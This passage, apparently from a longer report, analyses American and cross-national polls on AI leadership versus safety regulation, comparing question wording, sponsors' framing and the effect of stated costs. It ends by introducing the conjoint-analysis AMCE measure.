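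Using similar cutoffs removes most of the difference. Only 45% of RAND's respondents gave leadership a 9 or 10, about the same as Pew's 43%. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists 22% who answered "extremely important", 21% "very important" and 34% "somewhat important". Together these make 77%, close to RAND's 72% and Gallup's 79%. All three surveys are therefore consistent with a large majority that sees some value in leading and a minority that feels strongly about it. In the AP-NORC poll, a share about as large as that minority gave a high rating to competing with China, the lowest-rated goal.

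The third of Americans who think leadership in AI is "somewhat important" matter most for AI policy, because they could easily give it up for something they care about more. In its headline, RAND counts similar people as evidence that the public wants to win the race, while a reader of Pew's headline figure might not notice them.

Views on the importance of leadership also differ by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, counting people who lean toward each party, called it extremely or very important. The age gap was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving it that rating, compared with 26% of those under 30. Young adults were also more concerned than older adults about AI's pace in AP-NORC's poll, so many of them may see little conflict between caution and their other goals.

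Pew's question doesn't mention China, but in the survey questionnaire, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026), it comes right after a question about whether the United States or China is more advanced in AI. This order may have raised the ratings among people who distrust China, or lowered them among people tired of hearing about the rivalry.

Some people want the United States to lead in AI for reasons that have little to do with China. RAND found that respondents who were more familiar with AI gave American leadership higher ratings, even after accounting for sex, education and age, but were no more concerned than others about China becoming the leader. RAND's explanation is that people who know the technology see opportunities in it, while worry about Chinese leadership reflects a broader view of China. If so, some supporters of American leadership would be moved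 more by an argument about losing the benefits of AI than by one about losing the race.

### Leadership against caution

Fox News made voters choose between careful AI development and rapid development to beat China, and careful development won by 80% to 19%. Only the rapid option has an obvious drawback, since "rapid" suggests haste, especially next to "careful". The careful option includes no warning that the United States would lose its lead or even develop AI more slowly. A voter who thinks careful companies will make better products could choose it and still expect the United States to beat China.

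In the same poll, 63% were extremely or very concerned about AI, so at least 17% of voters chose careful development without being that concerned.

Another problem is that the rapid option is worded as a way to "maintain" a lead that few Americans think the country has. In June 2026, Pew found that 12% of US adults thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI, 36% thought China was more advanced, 18% considered them about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Fox polled voters half a year earlier, and they may have been more confident. But the wording doesn't fit the views of people who believe China is already ahead, and they might have responded differently to an option about catching up.

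Gallup's question is a better test because it includes a drawback for each option. Keeping the rules might mean slower development, and going as fast as possible might mean fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

Most of these people also thought it was important for American AI to be the most advanced. Since 79% of adults held that view and 80% would keep the rules, at least 59% must have held both views. At least 70% thought an American lead was important but didn't choose speed.

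These answers can be consistent, because the United States could develop AI more slowly without falling behind. If it were two years ahead, a six-month delay would leave it ahead. Respondents could also imagine that China might slow down, or that American companies had talent and computing power to spare. And polls about AI's pace suggest that many people don't see slower development as much of a sacrifice.

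The word "maintain" may also have raised support, because it implies that rules already exist and that going fast would mean taking protection away. A question about whether to add new rules might have produced less support. As Vigers and Lall point out, Gallup didn't explore which rules people wanted to keep, and some respondents may have been thinking of data breaches more than powerful AI systems.

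The Human Artistry Campaign's poll is weaker evidence on this point. Jones reports that guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology, but this compares the popularity of separate statements and doesn't show which one people would give up. "Technology" is also much broader than AI, and could include chips, electric cars and solar panels. The result does fit AP-NORC's poll, in which human control rated far higher than competing with China, and AP-NORC wasn't campaigning for copyright protection.

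### When caution might mean falling behind

Pollsters put more pressure on respondents when they warn that rules could let China take the lead, but none of them presents that as certain. Change Research asked in 2026 about "potentially" ceding the lead, Napolitan described regulations that "might" help China, and Politico asked about "potentially" falling behind. Respondents who doubted the warning could ignore it, so a question that described losing the lead as certain would probably reduce support for caution further.

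In Change Research's March 2025 poll, most voters, including most supporters of each party, still preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. In April 2026, a majority again preferred stricter rules, this time even if China might take the lead. Swartz writes only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it in the second poll, so Republican support may have fallen below half, either because the question mentioned China or because opinion had changed over the year. Swartz gives no percentages for the choice in either year, so the size of any fall is unclear.

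Napolitan's poll found a narrower lead for caution, with 43% of voters thinking it riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation and 33% thinking it riskier to impose strict regulation that might help China. For a simple random sample of 1,000, the margin of error on that 10-point lead would be about 5.4 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But RMG Research, which did the interviews, used quotas and an online sample, so that margin is only approximate. Nearly a quarter of voters weren't sure, which is reasonable since they had to compare two chains of events they know little about.

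Napolitan News Service reports that 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats thought limited regulation was the bigger risk. The six-point difference could easily be due to chance in subgroups of a few hundred people, but the result is surprising because Pew's survey might lead one to expect Republicans to favor the race with China much more than Democrats do. Republicans who rate American leadership highly may still want AI companies to be regulated.

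### The Politico poll

Politico published its poll in mid-September 2026, during the public argument about a slowdown. Sixty-three percent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that danger. Many, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping a lead over countries such as China.

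This result is the least favorable of these to supporters of caution, even though the question raised the possibility of human extinction. Taken literally, it means that some Americans would accept that risk rather than come second to China.

There are several more sensible ways to read the result. "A real possibility" has no number attached, so someone who thinks the danger is small might accept it in exchange for large and likely benefits. Others may doubt that an American slowdown would make anyone safer. If the danger comes from advanced AI itself, and China would build the same systems a year later, the United States would lose its influence over how the technology develops without removing the danger. Someone with this view could be terrified of AI and still oppose a slowdown by one country. Politico's question can't distinguish them from someone who simply values winning more.

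The contradiction may also apply to fewer people than it seems. If "split" means that exactly half of the respondents would accept a slowdown, and 63% see a real possibility of disaster, then at least 13% of respondents must see that possibility and still reject a slowdown. That is only about a fifth of the people who see the danger. The other four-fifths could all accept a slowdown. In that case, about three-quarters of those who reject it would not see a real possibility of disaster, and most people's views on a slowdown would be consistent with their fears. But the same percentages are also compatible with everyone who rejects a slowdown seeing the danger.

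Goddard gives no figures for Trump's voters or for the exact split. Pew's 20-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on leadership roughly suggests how far apart the two sides may be. But Trump's voters and Republicans aren't the same group, and it is easier to rate leadership highly than to accept a danger for it.

Trump's position could account for part of the difference. He had publicly cited China as a reason not to slow down AI, and voters often adopt the views of a politician they support. People who already saw China as a threat may also have been more likely to vote for him. A single poll can't separate these explanations. If voters are following Trump, a change in his position could bring many of them to support a slowdown, but he would have less influence over their view of China if they held it before they supported him.

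Politico also asked about slowing AI down and risking the US lead in a single question, and Republicans were already less enthusiastic than Democrats about both. Only about half of Republicans in AP-NORC's poll thought AI was developing too fast, and a majority in Pew's rated the US lead as highly important. When Gallup asked about keeping existing rules, 79% of Republicans agreed, even if that meant slower development. The split in Politico's poll is therefore poor evidence that Trump's voters would oppose independent testing or an off switch, since neither has to make the United States lose its lead.

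### Does the race argument weaken support?

Cruz and others who use the China argument can cite a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project. The project asked respondents whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it, then asked the same respondents again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

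| Policy on AI development | Before considering China | After considering China |
|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid development | 66% | 50% |
| Allow rapid development | 19% | 33% |

Support for limits fell 16 points and support for rapid development rose 14, so the lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. This is the most direct evidence that the race argument persuades people, and it is consistent with the difference between polls. Among people who chose a side, 90% favored caution in Gallup's poll, where the drawback was slower development, and 81% did in Fox's. In Napolitan's poll, where strict rules might let China lead, 57% favored caution, close to the 60% that the New Majority Project recorded after raising the subject of China.

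These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect. The polls differ in much more than their references to China. For example, Napolitan asked about risks, while Gallup asked about priorities. The New Majority Project avoided this problem by repeating its question, but it had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China. Being asked again can suggest to people that their first answer was wrong. Respondents also heard a reason to speed up but none to slow down, whereas in a real campaign each side would make its case. The poll is also older and seems to date from before most people had much experience of AI.

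How a pollster describes the threat can reverse the result. In the same New Majority Project poll, 43% agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. In Napolitan's poll, 43% instead said that limited regulation was the bigger risk. The New Majority Project named the Communist Party and treated its lead as something that had happened. Napolitan asked about regulations that might give "countries like China" the lead. To choose that answer, people have to connect regulation at home to a lead abroad, and apparently some don't.

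Zhang and Dafoe tested race arguments more rigorously in their 2018 arms-race experiment, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Instead of the warning about escalation, some respondents read a short news article that argued the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official.

The article about staying ahead didn't noticeably change how many people wanted to invest more in military AI, or how many wanted to cooperate with China on common safety standards and research.

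This is a better design than the New Majority Project's because the articles were randomly assigned. But every respondent, including those in the control group, had already read about an arms race, so the nationalist article may have had little further effect. The experiment also didn't cover limits on AI companies at home, which Cruz and his opponents are arguing about. A pollster could test that by telling a random half of a sample that a specific safety rule might help China, then asking everyone whether they support the rule.

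### Wanting both

The other reading is that most people want both American leadership and safety rules, and see no need to choose between them unless a pollster requires it. Gallup's overlap of at least 59% is good evidence for this. So is Change Research's March 2025 poll, in which majorities supported maintaining America's lead, slowing China's progress in AI and adopting stricter rules at home, so many of the same people must have supported all three.

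The 2018 experiment found something similar on military AI. Respondents could agree both that the United States should invest more to avoid falling behind China and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for competing was almost unrelated to support for cooperating.

Some voters see an American lead in AI as useful for safety. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, half of voters thought the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and demanding tests. Only 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The poll was by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path for AI, and its wording makes caution more appealing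 by letting people keep the American advantage and use it to protect everyone. But the question also includes a position that the other polls leave out, since someone who wants to stay ahead *in order to* enforce safety has no good answer to Fox's question.

Cooperation is another way to avoid the choice. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% alone. Even among Republicans, only 19% wanted the country to develop it alone. But cooperating with allies doesn't prevent China from moving ahead, and people doubt that China would keep a promise to slow down. In the New Majority Project's poll, 74% didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, including 66% of Democrats. Respondents in 2018 were a little more hopeful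 about particular subjects. On average, they saw a 48% chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values, and a 40% chance that they could cooperate on surveillance.

The two readings are compatible because people can want both goals, prefer safety when they have to choose, and still become less sure of that preference when it means giving up American leadership. In the New Majority Project's poll, respondents still favored limits on rapid development over speed by 17 points, even though they had just considered the threat from China. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that mentioning China turns the public against safety.

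How much the argument about competition with China matters probably depends on the safety measure. It is easier to imagine the country falling behind because of a pause on advanced AI than because of a requirement to publish test results. Navigator Research found a similar difference for data centers. An argument that mentioned China did much better against a call to slow or stop construction than against a call for consumer protections, though the argument also promised jobs and growth. Still, a politician who wants to use China to defeat a testing requirement would first have to convince voters that a few months of testing could make the country lose its lead.

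## Support for safety rules when the costs are stated

Opponents of AI safety rules warn about falling behind China. They also argue that testing delays useful products, that companies will pass the cost on to customers, and that officials will gain too much power over a private industry. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should stay under human control may never have thought about these objections.

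Pollsters can measure how much the costs of safety rules affect support by showing people the objections before they answer. Three surveys since the summer of 2025 have done this in some detail. They differ in how much respondents read and in how much the sponsor had at stake.

### A sentence from each side

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, designed and ran a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The sample came from opt-in panels, and the margin of error was 4.2 points. For each of eight proposals, respondents read short arguments from supporters and opponents. On required safety tests, for example, opponents argued that the bill "would slow innovation and give the government too much control over AI development". The table gives AIPI's topline results.

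| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Democrats' support | Republicans' support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must run safety tests before releasing the most powerful systems | 71% | 13% | 16% | 72% | 72% |
| Companies must protect powerful models from foreign governments | 70% | 14% | 17% | 65% | 71% |
| Protect AI company employees who report dangers | 69% | 14% | 17% | 68% | 70% |
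| Formal safety review of advanced models before release | 65% | 19% | 15% | 64% | 66% |
| Give the federal AI testing office a basis in law | 64% | 17% | 20% | 67% | 66% |
| Limit sharing of AI software and hardware with adversaries | 64% | 16% | 19% | 61% | 72% |
| Government experts test models for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% | 56% | 65% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% | 19% | 55% | 49% |

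Every proposal had more than twice as much support as opposition. The proposal for shared international standards was the only one that lacked majority support among Republicans. It was also the only one whose opponents warned that China would carry on without restrictions, an argument that weakens support for caution in other polls too.

Requiring companies to run tests was 12 points more popular than having government experts run them, although opponents complained about government power in both cases. Voters may prefer that officials not do the testing, but the order of the questions may also have contributed to the gap. The question about government experts was the survey's first on AI, whereas respondents had read repeatedly about bioweapons and losing control of AI before they reached the bill on required tests, which may have made them more cautious. Democrats liked government testing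 less than Republicans did, probably because the question described something the Trump administration was already doing.

AIPI also asked voters whether they agreed with three statements about control, without presenting objections. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. On average, 84% agreed, 7% disagreed and about 10% weren't sure. For the eight proposals presented with objections, an average of 65% were in support, 18% were opposed and 18% weren't sure.

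The 19-point difference in support doesn't isolate the effect of objections, because the proposals are also more specific than the statements. Still, at least 27% of voters wanted an off switch but didn't support government testing of advanced models. Most voters who want AI kept under control also support rules to do it, but a substantial minority support only the principle.

The statements are easy to agree with. The one about Congress combines a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control with a proposal for what Congress should do about it, so a person who doubts the risk can't say so separately. The off-switch statement leaves out who would use the switch and what it would cost to build. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that it didn't specify a mechanism, and describes several that researchers have discussed, such as controlling access to specialized chips, withdrawing a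 model from its users, or cutting the power to a data center. A voter could easily support one of these and be alarmed by another.

### Pairs of approaches

Most of AIPI's remaining policy questions were forced choices. In one, respondents first read that some officials feared red tape and slower innovation, while others wanted a review like the one for new drugs. They then chose between "light-touch oversight", in which the government "would rely mostly on companies to test their own AI models", and "safety review", in which it "would create a formal review process for the most advanced AI models". Respondents preferred safety review by 68% to 20%.

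| Winning approach | Losing approach | Result | Democrats for the winner | Republicans for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails | No regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% | 77% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% to 19% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal safety review | Light-touch oversight | 68% to 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Mandatory guardrails | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% | 64% | 69% |
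| Required government review | Voluntary government review | 65% to 22% | 70% | 62% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% | 56% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% to 24% | 67% | 61% |

Support for the ban depended on the alternative. The ban would make it illegal to build more powerful systems until research proved them safe, and 63% of voters preferred it to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to guardrails. At least 42% therefore preferred the ban to no regulation but not to guardrails. Similarly, support for a ban on new data centers in the respondent's community was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules and 38% when it was data centers with guardrails.

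The AI Policy Institute says it measured preferences mainly through forced choices, "with each option paired against its strongest objection". That description fits the question about light-touch oversight, but not the choice between guardrails and no regulation, which produced the largest majority of any forced choice. Under the guardrails option, companies would have to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons and from evading human control. Its wording includes no delay, expense or new bureaucracy. Under the no-regulation option, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the wording includes no benefit.

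Few politicians defend having no rules at all, so 8% is also a poor estimate of how many voters lean toward the industry's side. When the alternative was one that companies or officials actually propose, such as company-led standards or voluntary review, between 19% and 24% chose it, and oversight still won easily. These questions are better evidence of support for oversight than the 78% for guardrails over no regulation, because the alternatives are more realistic.

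The report also says that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran split-sample experiments, in which random parts of the sample get different versions of a question. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows that between 1,005 and 1,007 people answered each policy question, so evidently everyone answered every version. None of the published policy results come from randomized wording. The report's finding that support for oversight holds across eight "framings" is based on the same people's answers to eight different questions, and some respondents may have been trying to stay consistent.

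The topline also doesn't mention rotating the order of the answers. In all ten forced choices between approaches, including three about data centers, the more popular answer is printed second. If respondents always saw the answers in that order, it probably didn't help the more popular ones, because people who read a list of answers tend to favor those at the top.

Party differences are larger than the report suggests. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to prefer a temporary ban to no regulation, and 12 points more likely to choose formal review over light-touch oversight. The report calls party differences negligible and gives the widest in the study as 11 points, on export controls. A majority of each party did choose the same side on all seven questions in the table.

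### Younger voters and the objections

In AIPI's crosstabs, support is weakest among voters under 35. Given a choice between guardrails and no regulation, 75% of them chose guardrails and 8% chose the alternative. But after reading arguments for and against required safety tests, 46% supported the tests and 32% opposed them. Among voters aged 65 and over, 84% chose guardrails and 83% supported the tests. Of the eight proposals presented with objections, five had support from less than half of voters under 35, although more of them supported than opposed each of the eight.

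This might mean that objections about innovation and government power persuade younger people far more than older ones. Careless answers from younger members of opt-in panels, which seem to have affected the poll about the Holocaust, might also explain part of the result, but they can't explain most of it. If some respondents had clicked at random among the three answers, about a third of them would have chosen "no regulation". Only 8% of the group chose it, so at most about 24% can have been clicking at random, and they would account for no more than 8 points of the 32% who opposed testing. This calculation assumes that people read the longer questions as carefully as the shorter ones, which they may not have done.

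With 215 people under 35, the margin of error on each figure is about 9 points. A University of Maryland survey found the opposite pattern a year earlier. Among adults aged 18 to 34 who had read ten arguments about testing, 84% favored it, five points more than among all adults. The survey covered AI that decides on loans, jobs and benefits. Young people may want someone to check such systems before the systems make decisions about them, but be less willing to wait for a new version of a chatbot.

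### Costs to companies and costs to the country

Survey questions that state objections in a sentence or two usually combine several costs, so the results don't show which one changes people's minds. Fathom's *AI Governance* describes a survey designed to separate them. Fathom, a nonprofit that develops ways of governing AI, says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from corporations. The public affairs firm Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online for Fathom from January 29 to February 4, 2026.

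Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes the survey's three steps. People first rated the importance of 20 principles for "a good future with AI". They then judged principles with a cost attached, such as liability for companies or higher costs for taxpayers. Finally, they chose between conflicting positions.

Respondents rated child safety highest. Fathom reports that 90% called it very important, while Axios reports only that 90% called it important for someone to verify that children's AI products are safe. The next highest priorities were accountability for harm, standards that outsiders can verify, and keeping human reasoning rather than replacing it.

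When the question mentioned a drawback, 87% still considered accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% said the same of verification "even if it slows innovation". Fathom concludes that support "barely moved". But these percentages are for "total importance", which combines stronger and weaker answers, while Fathom's headline figures for the principles stated without drawbacks are for "very important" alone. The total would have stayed the same even if many people had moved from "very" to "somewhat" important after reading about the drawback.

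The stated drawbacks were also mild. Holding a company accountable for harm mostly means making it liable, so people who want accountability will see liability as the point of the policy. Slower innovation isn't a drawback for people who already think AI is moving too fast. The question about independent standards in the September Quinnipiac University Poll, which also found 86% in favor, has the same weakness.

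Respondents were much less united about costs to the country. In the ratings, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, until experts better understand the risks. According to Axios, support for international cooperation on such a slowdown was 47%, and it dropped to 34% when cooperation required the United States to give up some control.

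Yet when Fathom made people choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its own path, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose full control. Since only 34% supported coordination when it meant ceding control, at least 15% of respondents must have chosen it here without supporting it on those terms. They apparently disliked giving up control but disliked having the United States act alone even more. Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could therefore cite this survey.

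Republicans were the only group to prefer national control. Heavy users of AI, who were more often young, male and Republican, were the most willing to give up safeguards for speed.

Respondents were also divided over child safety, the principle they had rated highest, at 90%. According to the report page for Fathom's *AI Governance*, the public was split between requiring companies to verify a product before launch and letting them release it sooner with continued monitoring. People who want products to be safe for children can still disagree about whether to check them before or after they go on sale.

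The light-touch option in AIPI's survey, which lost by 48 points, did not include active monitoring. The government would have stepped in mainly after something went wrong. Companies are likely to propose an option with active monitoring, which would compete more strongly with any testing requirement.

Fathom's respondents had little enthusiasm for public spending on AI. Only 36% thought it very important for the government to build public AI infrastructure, and 50% favored public infrastructure while 37% favored private companies. Worker policies were more popular, with 84% supporting retraining. When asked about the government's approach, 59% favored actively helping workers and 32% favored leaving them to adapt to the market. Since even the least popular worker policy had 71% support, people were probably approving of help in general rather than choosing among programs. Asking whether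 they would accept a tax to fund one of these programs would be a harder test of their support.

The sample may have been unusually favorable to AI. Axios reports that 40% of respondents were excited about it, 23% were concerned and 35% were both. In AIPI's poll four months later, 18% were more excited and 56% were more concerned. Differences in question wording explain part of the gap. But if the sample overrepresented enthusiasts, public support for safeguards was probably higher than the survey found, because heavy users supported them least.

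### Ten arguments before a verdict

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between July 30 and August 7, 2025, with a margin of error of 3 points. Its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes about 20 minutes. It starts with a briefing on what AI can do, including its possible benefits for medicine and road safety, and on the harm some systems have caused.

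Respondents then considered a proposal to make AI pass tests before anyone uses it for decisions such as those about loans, jobs, medical coverage or government benefits. The government or an independent tester would check that the system followed regulations, protected private data and didn't treat some groups worse than others. A system that failed couldn't go into general use. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order, and rated how convincing each was.

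| Argument | Side | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors have already caused irreversible harm | For | 47% | 84% |
| Companies have used AI to harm their own customers | For | 45% | 82% |
| Companies cut corners to beat their competitors | For | 40% | 84% |
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | For | 39% | 83% |
| Many AI programs are biased | For | 33% | 77% |
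| Officials could build their own bias into the tests | Against | 25% | 69% |
| Industry can set standards faster than government | Against | 22% | 64% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable | Against | 20% | 62% |
| Caution hurts innovation and raises prices | Against | 20% | 60% |
| The market will punish companies that harm customers | Against | 19% | 59% |

After all this, 79% favored required testing and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. Among independents, 46% knew little or nothing about recent AI developments, compared with fewer than 30% of Democrats and Republicans.

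Most people rated each objection convincing, so the researchers can't have made the opponents' case too weak to consider. But people didn't find it decisive. At least 48% of adults must have found the argument about officials' bias convincing and still favored testing. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, draws a similar conclusion in its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He thinks the public is wary of government regulation, but more wary of AI without constraints.

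The most convincing objection was about the power of officials, not money or innovation. A testing law could address it by requiring independent testers with published criteria, which would give officials less room to favor their own views. The objection about money is harder to address, because it is difficult to promise that testing will cost nothing.

The researchers asked for people's opinions on the proposal only after presenting the arguments, so the study can't show whether the arguments raised or lowered support. A March 2024 survey can't provide a baseline, because its respondents also read about the proposals. Support changed little between the two surveys, going from 81% in 2024 to 79% in 2025 for testing and from 77% to 78% for audits of systems already in use.

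Some of the 79% who favored the testing proposal were lukewarm about it. When asked separately to rate it from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% gave it at least a 6 and 15% gave it exactly 5, so at least 9% of adults favored the proposal but considered it tolerable at best. Support rose with income, from 72% in households with less than $30,000 a year to 87% in those with more than $150,000. Education probably explains some of that difference, since 93% of people with postgraduate degrees were in favor. But people with less money also have more reason to worry about higher prices, which the arguments against testing had mentioned.

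The study's clearest test of support for human control was a question about weapons. Respondents considered a treaty that would let AI find a target but require a person to decide whether to fire. A United Nations agency would inspect members' weapons. Sixty percent found it convincing to argue that AI may be more accurate than soldiers and that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage. Still, 74% favored working toward the treaty, as did 75% of Republicans. Support was down from 81% in 2024, the largest fall for any of the survey's six proposals.

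### The three surveys side by side

These results look further apart than they are, because the Maryland researchers let people answer only "favor" or "oppose", while 15% to 20% of AIPI's respondents weren't sure about a typical proposal. The last column of the table leaves out everyone without a preference.

| Survey | Question | For | Against | For, among those with a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
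| AIPI | Required safety tests by companies | 71% | 13% | 85% |
| Program for Public Consultation | Required tests of AI that makes important decisions | 79% | 20% | 80% |
| AIPI | Formal safety review | 65% | 19% | 77% |
| Program for Public Consultation | Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| AIPI | Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 72% |
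| AIPI | Shared international safety standards | 55% | 26% | 68% |
| Fathom | International coordination on AGI, or full US control | 49% | 41% | 54% |

Large majorities supported testing before release in both surveys that presented objections to it. Support was similar whether respondents read a one-sentence objection or five long ones, which suggests that it doesn't depend on ignorance of the opposing case. Support may, however, depend on the alternative offered. The Maryland respondents could favor both tests before use and audits afterwards, and nearly four-fifths favored each. If they had had to pick one, they might have split as Fathom's respondents did on children's products.

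Costs to companies hardly weaken support, and slower innovation weakens it only modestly. Loss of national control weakens it most. But the weapons treaty still had 74% support, even though it would give up considerable control by letting a UN agency inspect American weapons. Respondents had read a vivid description of what drones might do without human supervision, and the survey hadn't described the inspections as giving up control. "International coordination" on AGI is abstract by comparison. People seem more willing to accept limits on their own country when they can picture what the limits would prevent.

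These results don't show how much people would pay for safety rules. The Maryland survey mentioned higher prices without giving an amount, and a person who accepts higher prices in a questionnaire might not accept an extra $10 a month for software they use at work.

### What a sponsor can change

Accusations of bias are common in AI polling. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacks an AI survey by Blue Rose Research, the Democratic polling firm, for "leading questions and false choices". ITIF also had an interest, as a technology think tank that opposes precautionary rules for AI. It mainly objects that the firm tested which messages would move voters toward Democratic candidates and presented the result as public opinion. ITIF accepts that the public's anxieties about AI are real.

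A survey sponsor can get a favorable result without making anything up. It can offer a weak alternative, mention a drawback for only one side, or put the burden on someone the respondent doesn't mind burdening. An industry group could use the same methods to get the opposite result, for example by asking whether patients should get new AI tools as soon as they are ready, with close monitoring, or wait for federal approval.

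The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published its complete question wording, which shows that the guardrails option was presented without a drawback. The eight proposals it presented with objections are reasonably balanced, but the cover of its report features the 86% support for an off switch, which came from a question with no objection. AIPI also cites a 2023 check in which YouGov repeated some of its questions with identical wording and got similar results. That check supports the reliability of the panel but does not test the questions themselves, which AIPI's own staff reviewed.

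Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* links the survey to state bills that would set up independent verification of AI products, so Fathom, as the survey's sponsor, had reason to want strong support for verification. Yet it also reported that people were divided over verifying children's products before launch. That finding deserves extra weight because Fathom published it against its own interest.

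The Maryland researchers had experts from each side review their briefing and arguments. Some of the objections to testing draw on papers by the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, so respondents read arguments close to those that opponents make themselves. The program has its own, milder interest in the results. Kull, Lewitus and Thomas reported its 2024 findings in *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI*, and two of the three worked for Voice of the People, an organization that promotes this kind of consultation. The organization benefits when informed citizens agree across party lines, whatever the policy.

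Whether AIPI's questions included objections made a bigger difference to the results than whether the sponsor was AIPI, a campaigning institute, or the university. With objections included, 68% to 85% of AIPI's respondents with a preference supported the safety measures in the table, and the university's figures of 74% and 80% fall inside that range. If sponsorship were the main influence, AIPI should have found much more support than the university. Without objections, 91% to 93% of AIPI's respondents with a preference agreed with its three statements about control.

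## Safety or innovation: an experiment in seven countries

From May 15 to 18, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered American voters whether AI regulation should prioritize "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" or "Promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public". Eighty percent chose the first and 19% the second. The poll used the same methods as Fox's April survey and had the same margin of error, 3 points.

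Nearly 8 in 10 voters also said it was extremely urgent (40%) or very urgent (37%) for the government to address AI regulation. According to Balara, 84% of voters aged 65 and over called it urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. The age groups differed even more on whether to put the public or innovation first. The public came first for 88% of the oldest voters and 66% of the youngest, a gap of 22 points, compared with six points between Democrats and Republicans.

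Both answers include a drawback, which makes the question fairer than Fox's December 2025 question about careful or rapid development, but the result was the same. The drawbacks still aren't equally off-putting, because many people would welcome slower innovation and hardly anyone wants more risk to the public.

Even a perfectly balanced question of this kind would show only how many people prefer each option, not how strongly. Someone who slightly prefers protecting the public counts the same toward the 80% as someone who would accept almost any law to achieve it. A real bill also settles other matters, such as who writes the rules. A voter who wants the public protected but distrusts the federal government might choose either a safety law written by federal officials or a pro-innovation code written by industry. Fox asked who should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI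 (54% said the tech industry, 51% the federal government and 39% the states), but it asked about each separately, so nobody had to give up one preference to satisfy another.

### Nine pairs of proposals

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had people weigh these preferences against each other in a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of each policy package. Both are political scientists, at the universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm. The online survey panel company Dynata did the fieldwork in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recruited 14,239 adults, between 2,010 and 2,066 in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education.

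Every proposal had three features, each with two versions:

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | "people's safety against AI harms" | "technological innovation in AI" |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

This makes eight possible packages. Respondents saw two different packages side by side, chose the one they preferred and rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They did this three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, with the areas in random order. A short text introduced each area with its possible benefits and concerns. For the workplace, the benefits were productivity and economic growth, and the concerns were lost jobs and disrupted labor markets. With nine pairs per person, respondents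 judged 256,302 proposals altogether.

### The average marginal component effect

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), introduced the measure that researchers usually report from these experiments, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the average change in the probability that people choose a package when one feature switches and the package's other features stay the same. Under the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a methods paper, the average covers all respondents, all the packages that might appear on the other side, and all combinations of the remaining features. For safety in this experiment, the formula is

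AMCE = Σ π(*m*, *l*) × [*P*(safety, *m*, *l*) − *P*(innovation, *m*, *l*)],

where *m* is who develops the regulation, *l* is the level, *P* is the probability that people choose a package with those features over a randomly drawn opponent, and π is the share of packages with that combination of *m* and *l*. The sum runs over all four combinations.

The percentages in this table are invented. Each of the eight packages has its own probability of winning.

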